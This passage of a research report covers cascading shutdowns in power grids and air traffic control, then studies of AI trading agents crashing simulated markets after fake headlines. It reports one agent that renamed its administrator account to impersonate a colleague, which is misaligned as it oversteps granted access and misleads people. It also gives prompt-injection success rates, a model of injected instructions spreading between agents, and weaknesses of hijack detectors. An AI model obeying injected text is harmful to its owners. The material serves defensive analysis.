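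| Time | What disconnected or cut its output | Power lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:52:33 | Small generators reacting to the voltage disturbance | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| 4:52:33 | Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| 4:52:34 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| 4:52:34 | Small generators reacting to the speed of the frequency change | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
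| 4:53:31 | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
| 4:53:58 | Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW | 1,878 MW |

ESO had enough automatic reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. A control fault at Hornsea and a discrepancy between three speed signals at Little Barford had already pushed total losses above that before the small generators made the shortage worse.

These generators have "loss of mains" protection, which networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?* explains is there to shut down part of a local network safely when it becomes isolated from the main grid. One version uses the rate of change of frequency as its trigger, because the frequency of a small isolated network tends to drift quickly. But the frequency of the whole grid also changes quickly after a large loss of generation. If the spinning machines on a 50 Hz grid store E megawatt-seconds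 of energy, a sudden loss of P megawatts makes the frequency fall at an initial rate of

50P / (2E) hertz per second.

If E is 200,000, a round figure for illustration, a loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.125 Hz per second, which was the shutdown threshold on many of the small generators. A loss just larger than the reserve could therefore cause further losses.

The reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, but the first gas turbine then tripped and the frequency fell again. As it passed 49 Hz, more equipment disconnected unexpectedly, and ESO modelled the net effect as another 200 MW of lost generation. At 48.8 Hz an automatic scheme cut off 931 MW of demand, leaving about 1.1 million customers without power. The frequency was back at 50 Hz by 4:57 p.m., and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

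Without the 350 MW loss, the total loss after the first gas turbine tripped would have been 1,341 MW. The grid had just withstood a loss of 1,481 MW, so the frequency would probably have stayed above 48.8 Hz.

Some of the worst disruption occurred because trains were hard to restart after an automatic shutdown. About 60 trains shut down when the grid frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a visit from a technician before they could move again. The low frequency lasted a few minutes, but the stranded trains blocked lines in and out of London on a Friday evening.

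### July 10, 2024: data centres that counted to three

Demand can disconnect as abruptly as supply. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line in Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The engineering consultant Stradford (2025) identifies the state as Virginia.

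After a fault, a line's breakers normally reconnect it automatically, because most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another dip in voltage. The voltage in the area dropped to 25–40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for between 42 and 66 milliseconds each time.

Data centres have batteries that, in many designs, take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some of these data centres also counted the dips, and three within a minute switched the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

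The grid's protection and the data centres' protection had each worked as intended, but nobody had coordinated them. If the data centres' protection had required five dips in a minute, it would not have tripped, because the fifth dip came 76 seconds after the first. That setting would have worked for this fault, but another line might reconnect on a different schedule, so the data-centre owners would need to know the schedules of the lines that supply them.

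The loss of demand left the grid with too much power, so the frequency and voltage rose. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) examines similar drops in demand at cryptocurrency mines.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when more than 3,000 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the same regional grid after one line fault. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, estimates that this was about 3% of the grid's demand at the time. The grid operator reported no effect on reliability. Savalia argues that the equipment tripped together because operators had reused the same designs across campuses. Each owner also had a good reason to choose a sensitive setting, since a false trip mostly harms the grid, while a computer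 crash can do the owner far more harm than switching to batteries.

### April 28, 2025: disconnections that raised the voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was a cascade in which each disconnection strengthened the signal that triggered the next. The trigger was high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, identifies three major groups of trips:

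| Time | Region of Spain | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 p.m. | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 p.m. | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 p.m. | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

Many of these plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected, the grid lost that absorption and the voltage rose further, pushing other plants towards their thresholds. Wind and solar plants mostly absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so even a planned cut in output could raise the voltage.

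The thresholds left very little room between permitted operating voltages and automatic shutdown. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish rules let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to trip below the required level, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

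Where the voltage was measured also mattered. At the first major trip, the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, within its normal range, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The relay had acted on a correct reading from the other side of a transformer, on a 220 kV connection shared by several plants, but that reading poorly represented the wider grid.

By 12:33:19 the power grids of Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe's, and five seconds later their last link to France disconnected. The two countries lost all of their mainland supply, about 31,500 MW according to Digital Substation. Restoring it took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

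Automatic load shedding started, but it used the wrong trigger for this emergency. It responds to low frequency, which usually means that demand exceeds supply. Here the frequency fell only after the voltage had begun to rise uncontrollably. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that load shedding can worsen high voltage, because cutting demand lightens the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Two Spanish utilities paid for the review and have a stake in who is blamed, but ENTSO-E also attributes the failure of load shedding to the high voltage.

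The expert panel found no single cause. Operators had some equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand and ran out of time. More spinning machinery would not have prevented the blackout, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) stresses in answer to critics of renewable energy. In the panel's simulations with more of it, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with Europe's grid.

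### Ride-through, staggering and load shedding

Ride-through rules require equipment to stay connected through a disturbance of a given size and length. For example, *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) describes a programme to raise Great Britain's rate-of-change threshold from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second, or to 0.5 for thermal generators. On the illustrative grid above, raising the threshold to 1 Hz per second would increase the loss needed to reach it from 1,000 MW to 8,000 MW.

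A higher threshold can also cause missed trips. If part of a local network does lose its connection to the grid, its generators may keep it live for longer, which could endanger repair crews. Raising the threshold is still worthwhile if separate safeguards protect those crews, because the old setting let an ordinary large fault disconnect generators across the country.

Regulators are now applying the same idea to data centres. Savalia reports that ride-through requirements took effect in Texas on August 1, 2026, and that the US energy regulator has told NERC to file standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. Savalia concedes that some existing sites cannot comply without a redesign.

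Staggered thresholds prevent plants from all disconnecting at the same reading. Suppose ten plants trip on high voltage and each trip raises the voltage by 0.5 kV. If all ten have a threshold of 435 kV, they trip together. If their thresholds are 435, 436, 437 kV and so on, the first trip raises the voltage only to 435.5 kV and the cascade stops. But if each trip raised the voltage by 1.5 kV, it would set off the next one and all ten would still disconnect. The gaps between thresholds must therefore be larger than the effect of a single trip.

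Time delays can also be staggered. A line relay acts immediately on most faults on its own line, while a backup relay farther away waits to give the nearer one time to clear the fault. In 2003 the backup delay was only a second or two, which was long enough to clear a short circuit but far too short to relieve an overload.

Planned load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The North American scheme that the task force described in 2003 began at about 59.3 Hz, on a grid that normally runs at 60 Hz, and cut at least 25–30% of demand in steps as the frequency fell. Generators were supposed to stay connected until after the last step. In the 2003 blackout, many disconnected before then, so supply was shrinking while the scheme cut demand.

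Designers of a load-shedding scheme also need to know what it will switch off. In 2019, Britain's scheme disconnected Newcastle airport. A Cambridge working paper, *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us*, points out that cutting off a neighbourhood also cuts off its small generators, which makes the scheme less effective.

### August 28, 2023: one flight plan and two identical computers

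A shutdown can also spread through a queue of work. On August 28, 2023, one unusual flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company.

The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid. Its route included two navigation points with the code DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. The software needed to extract the part of the route that crossed the UK. When it searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, it matched the French code to the American point, thousands of miles before the aircraft would reach the UK. The software could not process the route and shut itself down.

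The backup took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, so it hit the same error and also shut down. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. An identical backup protects against a broken machine, but an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too, which is known as a common-cause failure. When faulty price bands disrupted the New York Stock Exchange in June 2024, the backup site helped because it still ran the old software.

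The software was designed to stop when it met an error it could not resolve. Controllers use route data to keep aircraft apart, and a wrong route may be more dangerous than a missing one. Controllers had about four hours of stored flight data, so the shutdown did not immediately endanger anyone in the air. But staff had to enter new flight plans by hand and could handle only a small fraction of the usual number, so NATS restricted flights. Engineers took about six hours to restore the system, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

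The software stopped far more than it needed to. It could have set the one plan aside, alerted a person and processed the next. Staff would have had hours to enter that route by hand before the aircraft reached the UK. The system had already processed more than 15 million plans, so a single failure was much more likely to come from an odd plan than from a broken system.

Rejecting single messages is also risky, because corrupted software might reject some flight plans and mishandle others without raising an error. A second threshold, such as stopping the whole system after five rejected plans in ten minutes, would remove much of that risk. NATS later added a filter to catch plans of this kind before they reached the software, and installed a permanent fix.

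### When a local stop is safe

A local stop is safe when nobody depends on the stopped equipment, or when others have enough spare capacity to take over its work. The share-trading agent from the first section can stop at any time, because other traders don't depend on its 100 shares. But if a firm that does much of the buying in a share stops, sellers must turn to the buyers who remain. The pauses of August 2015 also did harm by removing prices that other traders relied on. If many AI agents halted together, the people or systems that took over their work would need enough spare capacity for all of it at once.

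A shutdown can spread a failure despite spare capacity if it moves other equipment towards its own shutdown threshold. The data centres that disconnected in July 2024 did so because voltage was low, and disconnecting raised it, so they did not push other data centres to disconnect. In Spain, generators disconnected because voltage was high, and disconnecting raised it further. Before installing a breaker, an engineer can check whether tripping it would move the quantity that triggers it closer to other equipment's thresholds.

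Whether a shutdown spreads a failure also depends on how many other units share its threshold. A single 5 MW generator can disconnect from Great Britain's grid with no noticeable effect, but seventy with the same threshold would remove 350 MW at once. Small generators removed that much in 2019, when the grid had already used up its reserve.

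## What happens when AI trading agents read a false headline?

Language models that trade shares tend to sell everything they hold when they read bad news, even if the news has no source. Wang and Saxena tested three models with such news, then simulated a market in which agents traded as those models had. A few hundred agents crashed the simulated market after a single fake headline. The exchanges' own trading pause never started, but adding simple rules outside the language model prevented the crash. The evidence for how the models respond is fairly solid, but the number of agents needed for a crash is much less certain because it depends on how the researchers built their market.

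### What the published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena found 127 papers on financial agents and kept the 15 that describe a complete trading agent in enough detail to assess. They scored each design on nine measures, which they call FARSIGHT, including how quickly an agent can react to a shock and whether it checks its sources. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without first calling the language model. Fourteen of the agents read news, but none both records where each item came from and requires a second source to confirm it.

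Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used, the model writes a stop-loss price into its report, but no code acts on it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. FinMem's published code includes a cautious mode, but its programmers have switched it off.

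These gaps are less dangerous because none of the seven programs can place an order with a broker. They print a decision or test a strategy on past or simulated prices. The danger is that someone could connect one to a brokerage account and assume the code includes the safety features described in the paper. The broker's legally required limits would still apply, but they would not stop a sale of a few hundred shares.

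ContestTrade and FinRobot also run code written by the model directly on the owner's computer. The model's input includes news, so an instruction hidden in an article could cause the computer to run an attacker's program, which no trading limit can prevent.

### What the models did with a headline

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang and Saxena told each model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil, and gave it the recent prices. The model had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and whether the position was new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half the cases also included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 cases three times.

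DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When they sold, they almost always sold all 300 shares. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. A longer prompt, in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution, did not stop them from selling.

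Selling was arguably reasonable, since the share price would probably have fallen if the report had been true, and the models had no way to check it. Many people sold Emulex shares in 2000 for the same reason. The size of the sales is harder to defend, since a trader who doubts a story can sell part of a holding and wait.

Without a headline, the models behaved quite differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

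The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex press release, the Associated Press tweet, a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, without Obama's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
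| Pentagon explosion | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually flagged the Associated Press and Pentagon stories as needing confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which looked like an official company announcement. Luna's response seems to depend on how official a story looks, which a forger can control.

When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recalled the incident rather than judging whether the claim was plausible. Testing a model on famous hoaxes can therefore make it look much safer than it is, because an attacker will write a new hoax.

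### From single sales to a crash

To find out what many such sales would do, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100. Every second, the price moves in proportion to the difference between the number of shares people want to buy and the number they want to sell, plus a little random noise. At first, each extra share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so a sale of 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. The simulation makes this effect up to five times larger when prices become volatile, because real buyers tend to withdraw then.

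Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar the price is too low, they buy 80 shares a second. If other people sell s shares a second for long enough, the price settles where the value traders buy them all, at a gap of about

s / 80 dollars.

For example, one of the simulation's shocks is a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6% on average.

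Each AI agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, which is roughly how long TradingAgents takes to decide. The agents decide at different times within each 240-second interval. They buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the first experiment, and an agent that sells always sells all its shares in one order.

The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted any price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With no agents, the fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. Luna and Gemini gave similar results.

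The formula suggests that a 5% fall should take about 340 agents. It took fewer because large orders sometimes arrived close together, and the resulting volatility made each later sale move the price further. 200 agents never caused a crash when the researchers removed the effect of volatility, or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders.

The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold their owners' shares at low prices. With 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. An attacker could profit without hacking any of the agents by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline and buying them back during the crash.

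Agents could also cause a crash without false news. DeepSeek tends to sell when a falling price has already cost it money, so 300 DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs. A larger simulated shock, modelled on the May 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna had no such effect because it ignored price changes.

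These price-driven results are less certain than the headline results because they depend on only a few answers for each market state. When the researchers resampled those answers, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the small fall into a crash in 40% to 100% of runs, and 800 Gemini agents did so in 0% to 100%.

### Which controls worked?

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that the published designs lack:

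- Source corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They use the broker's prices, not anything the model has read.
- A fast path freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's normal one-minute movement.

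They compared these with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the exchanges' five-minute pause. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
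| All three, without LULD | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Source corroboration eliminated the headline's effect but did nothing to prevent sales triggered by a falling price. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still crashed. It might fail that often in practice, because news outlets copy one another and a copied story can look like confirmation. Checking that a story comes from a reputable source is not enough either, since the Associated Press hoax came from the agency's real account.

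Hard limits stopped agents from selling after they had lost money, but the false headline made many agents sell before they had lost anything. About 6% of headline runs still crashed with hard limits in place.

The fast path was the best single control because it responded to the price fall regardless of the cause. It was also very sensitive. Random noise in the simulation has a standard deviation of about 8 cents over a minute, so the threshold of three standard deviations is at most 23 cents, and two agents could reach it by selling 300 shares each. The threshold would be wider for a real share, which is normally more volatile.

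To measure false trips, the researchers counted how often the fast path halted 400 agents during an hour with no shock:

| Model | Halts per calm hour at three standard deviations | At five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At ten minutes each, 2.4 halts could stop Gemini's agents for up to 24 minutes of every calm hour. That would be a serious problem for a strategy that trades throughout the day, but a minor one for an investor who trades once a week. With hard limits also in place, the looser threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

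LULD did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The orders arrived over four minutes, and LULD's reference price, a five-minute average, fell along with the market. In the table's run of 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2%, or about 2% a minute, which is close to the speed needed to reach a 5% band.

The result is so close to the threshold that details of the simulation could change it. The simulation uses a continuous average, but the real reference price changes in steps, which makes the band slightly easier to reach. Some of these crashes might therefore have triggered a real pause. But the simulated share is thinly traded, and many such shares have 10% bands, which are much harder to reach. Either way, a rule designed to let prices fall gradually will let many small sales through.

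### Should a limit halt the agent or sell its shares?

A conventional stop-loss sells a position once it has lost a set amount. This protects a single investor, but when Wang and Saxena replaced the halt at a 3% loss with an automatic sale in their simulation, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price down to other agents' thresholds, which triggered more sales and pushed it down further. The 2025 blackout in Spain spread in a similar way, as each generator that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest.

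The fast path did not help, because the automatic sales bypassed it. All 150 runs of the 2010-sized crash still ended in collapse. Stop-losses set at widely different prices would be less likely to trigger one another, but owners who copy the same design may well copy its 3% threshold too.

Halting leaves the owner holding shares that may fall further. To test this risk, the researchers simulated true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

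This result favours halting partly because the simulation's value traders always know what the share is worth and always bring the price back to it. In reality, a company under investigation for fraud may turn out to be worth nothing, and an agent that stopped trading at a 3% loss would still hold its shares as the price fell to zero. Somebody therefore still has to decide what to do with the position after a halt.

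Some commercial agents have limits outside the model. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four cryptocurrency trading agents run by their own company, Hygentra. The model chose each trade and its stop-loss, and separate software executed both. Over six and a half months, 97.5% of the money the agents lost was within the limits they had declared. But a configuration setting switched off the stop-losses from August 13 to 25, 2026.

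The company has an interest in presenting its agents as disciplined, and 82% of the trades were simulated. The study also had only four agents, far too few to show whether their stop-losses would trigger one another. The failure in August is its most useful evidence. Moving a limit out of the model protects the limit from a persuasive headline, but someone can still change the wrong setting.

### Why faster agents did worse

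In the simulation, faster decisions made crashes worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

By the formula, if all 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares over four minutes, the value traders have to absorb 500 shares a second, and the price falls by about $6. If the agents sell over one minute, the value traders have to absorb 2,000 shares a second, and the price falls by $25. Faster agents also see the lower price sooner and respond with more selling.

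Spreading decisions out makes a crash less likely. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Smaller orders also helped. When each agent split its sale into two orders, 200 agents caused a crash in 13–17% of runs, but 400 still caused one every time.

Giving the agents different instructions also delayed the problem but didn't remove it. Wang and Saxena gave them five personalities, including a long-term saver, a retiree and a day trader. The savers and value investors mostly ignored the headline, so 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 4% of runs, but 400 still caused one in every run. The personalities also created a new risk. Luna had never sold because of a falling price until it was told to act as a momentum trader, someone who follows price trends.

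These measures therefore raise the number of agents needed for a crash, so they help only while the actual number stays below that threshold. An owner can choose how fast an agent trades, but usually cannot know how many similar agents hold the same share. The fast path does not require this knowledge. With the fast path and the hard limits in place, even the agents that decided every minute had almost no effect on the crash.

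### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The most important weakness is that the simulated market is small. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the simulated price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded share. Wang and Saxena also tried markets up to ten times deeper and found that the number of agents needed grew roughly in proportion to depth, reaching about 1,500 in a market five times deeper.

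Those 1,500 accounts are only about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood has reported, but they would all have to hold the same stock, in positions worth about $30,000 each, and react to the same headline within a few minutes. This is plausible for a small company popular with individual investors, but much less likely for Microsoft or Exxon Mobil, whose names appeared in the prompts.

A real crash could be milder or worse than the simulated one, depending on how real buyers compare with the simulation's value traders. With 200 agents, doubling the number of value traders prevented a crash, so a share with many attentive buyers would be safer. However, the simulated buyers never run out of money or doubt their information. In August 2015, many real buyers withdrew because they no longer trusted the prices, and a market like that could fall further than the simulated one.

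The agents are also much simpler than real ones. They follow a table of earlier answers, cannot search for a second report and do not debate with other agents. The researchers partly addressed this by letting Luna make live decisions during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table. But nobody has yet shown what an agent would do if it could check the regulator's website before selling.

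The researchers chose both the shocks and the thresholds of the controls that stopped them, which gave the controls an advantage. The fast path suits sudden falls, and every simulated shock was sudden. A fall spread over several hours might never trip it, though the 3% loss limit would still apply. The researchers also never corrupted the price itself. If the broker's price feed froze, neither the fast path nor the loss limit would detect a fall, and only the position limit would still work.

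For now, the simulation describes a possible future more than current trading. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Accounts that individual investors hand over to agents are closer to the simulation.

### Do language models react alike?

A crash of this kind requires many agents to make the same mistake at once. Experiments without false news give some reason to doubt that they would. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models relied more on a share's underlying value than people did, varied less in their strategies, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

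Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found more human-like behaviour. They put 20 copies of one model in a market, told them to earn as much as possible, and repeated this with different models. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 units a period, and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14 units. The agents still expected recent price rises to continue, and they sometimes bid the price well above 14. Instructions could make these bubbles smaller or larger by discouraging or encouraging such habits.

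Ouyang and Sui also found that the agents' trades closely matched their stated expectations. People are less consistent, and often do nothing even when they expect prices to fall. This may help explain why the models in the headline experiment sold everything. A human investor who believes a bad report might still hesitate, forget or be at work, and that delay gives the company time to deny the report.

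These findings are consistent with the headline experiment. An agent that ignores other traders' actions can still react to an article in the same way as thousands of other agents, and its low variation makes this more likely. Wang and Saxena cite a study by Ross and colleagues in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a share together. The more capable models acted more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

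Using models from different companies is only a partial solution. In another study that Wang and Saxena cite, which covered more than 350 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. In Wang and Saxena's own simulation, markets with a mixture of all three models crashed after the headline as often as those with DeepSeek alone. But the mixture made the 2010-sized crash less severe, because Luna's agents did not sell in response to price.

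Central bankers have similar worries. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed to the risk of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's financial stability committee also examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information.

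Better evidence may come from BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market that BIS is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will use language models as portfolio managers, who usually hold many assets rather than just one share. According to the project's poster, researchers will compare these models with simpler rule-based programs and look for what makes their behaviour correlated. That comparison would help show how much of the risk comes from language models and how much from automated trading in general. The project was still under way in June 2026 and has not published results.

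### When the headline contains an instruction

Prompt injection can go further than a false headline by telling an agent what to trade. Wang and Saxena collected success rates from LivePI, a test of indirect injection against general-purpose agents. The attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate study, attacks that adapted to the model's defences succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

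These rates are much higher than the 0.5–8.5% in the public competition described in the first section, but they are not directly comparable because the competition counted only attacks that left no sign in the agent's final reply. None of these tests involved trading agents, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often an injected order to sell would work.

An injected instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on. If each message reaches k other agents, and each of them obeys and repeats it with probability p, one compromised agent will compromise an average of

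k × p

others. The instruction can keep spreading only if this number is above 1. At LivePI's lowest rate, 10.7%, that takes ten readers per message. The chance that the attack keeps spreading is then about 14%, but with 20 readers it is 85%. These figures are probably too high, because an agent that obeys an instruction will not always repeat it.

The formula still shows why a safer model may not be enough. Halving p makes no difference if k, the number of agents each message reaches, doubles. In StockAgent, one of the seven programs with published code, every agent reads every forum post, so k grows with each agent that joins. Limiting how many agents can read a message would slow the spread.

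Such a limit would not stop agents from affecting one another through prices. If an injected instruction makes 100 agents sell, the price falls, and uncompromised DeepSeek agents may sell because of the fall. Software that searches for compromised agents would find nothing wrong with them, but the fast path would still freeze their orders because it responds to the price, not the reason for the sale.

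## What should trigger a pause in an AI agent, and where should the trigger sit?

An AI agent needs several triggers, because each kind misses faults that the others catch. The most dependable ones count the agent's own actions, such as payments made or files deleted. Those counts need no outside data, so repetition and position limits still stopped the share-trading agent when its feed froze. The trigger should sit in the program that carries out the actions, where the language model cannot change it. Faults are so rare that most of the agents stopped by even a good detector will be healthy.

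### Three families of trigger

Input checks examine data before the agent uses it, behaviour checks monitor what the agent does, and outcome checks measure the results. The table gives an example of each for five kinds of agent. The thresholds are only illustrative.

| The agent | Input check | Behaviour check | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys shares | The price is recent and matches a second feed | More than 10 purchases in a row | A loss of 3% in a day |
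| Pays invoices | The bank details match those on file | More than $20,000 paid in an hour | A supplier reports a missing payment |
| Writes code | New packages come from an approved source | First use of a command that deletes files | Tests that passed yesterday now fail |
| Manages records | The record is unchanged since the agent read it | More than 50 records edited in an hour | Staff reverse more than 2% of the edits |
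| Runs equipment | Two of three sensors agree | A valve opens and closes repeatedly | The temperature leaves its safe range |

An input check can stop an error before it does harm, but it catches only what its designer thought to specify. An age limit, like those that lending programs apply to oracle prices, misses false data that is recent. A range check misses false values that fall within the range, and a provenance check misses false data posted from a genuine account.

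Input checks can also block harmless work. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, changed database records after an agent read them but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a failed validation, while others were harmless, such as an audit note. One check blocked the action whenever the record's version number had changed, and it stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe. A check on the specific conditions that made the action safe stopped none of them. Both checks blocked every unsafe action of the kinds the conditions covered. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three. Using both checks makes sense for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

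Checks on an agent's behaviour work even when nobody can tell whether the data is true. The design in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) caps each task at 100 calls to the model, 400 tool calls, 100 steps and 35 minutes. These caps stop a runaway loop, but they miss a harmful action at a normal pace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, so it would probably have stayed just within the caps above. A limit on repeated actions would have ended the waiting much sooner, but only a check for unusual tools could have caught the renaming.

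Outcome checks can catch a fault whatever its cause, but they act late. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible roughly two-thirds of a run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

A separate program that searched the record for contradictions might therefore trigger a pause much earlier. The study cannot show how often such a program would pause an agent unnecessarily, because it covered only failed runs, and successful runs may also contain apparent contradictions. The study also relied on a language model for its labelling.

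### Why most stops will be false

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a day, of which 10 are corrupt. Its detector catches 90% of the corrupt items and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Each day it produces

0.9 × 10 = 9 true stops and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about 8% of the stops are justified. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects injected instructions, found a similar drop for one detector. If one input in ten were an attack, 89% of its alarms would be correct, but if one in a thousand were, only 7% would be.

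Detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's tool calls can do much worse. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested one that, given a hijacked session and a normal one, scored the hijacked session higher about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. At one in a thousand, the rate in the example above, it would raise about 250. Published evaluations don't show this problem because attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of their test samples. Hiding the names of all the tools the detector had learned also raised its false-alarm rate from 19% to 66%, so an owner who gives an agent new tools should recheck the threshold.

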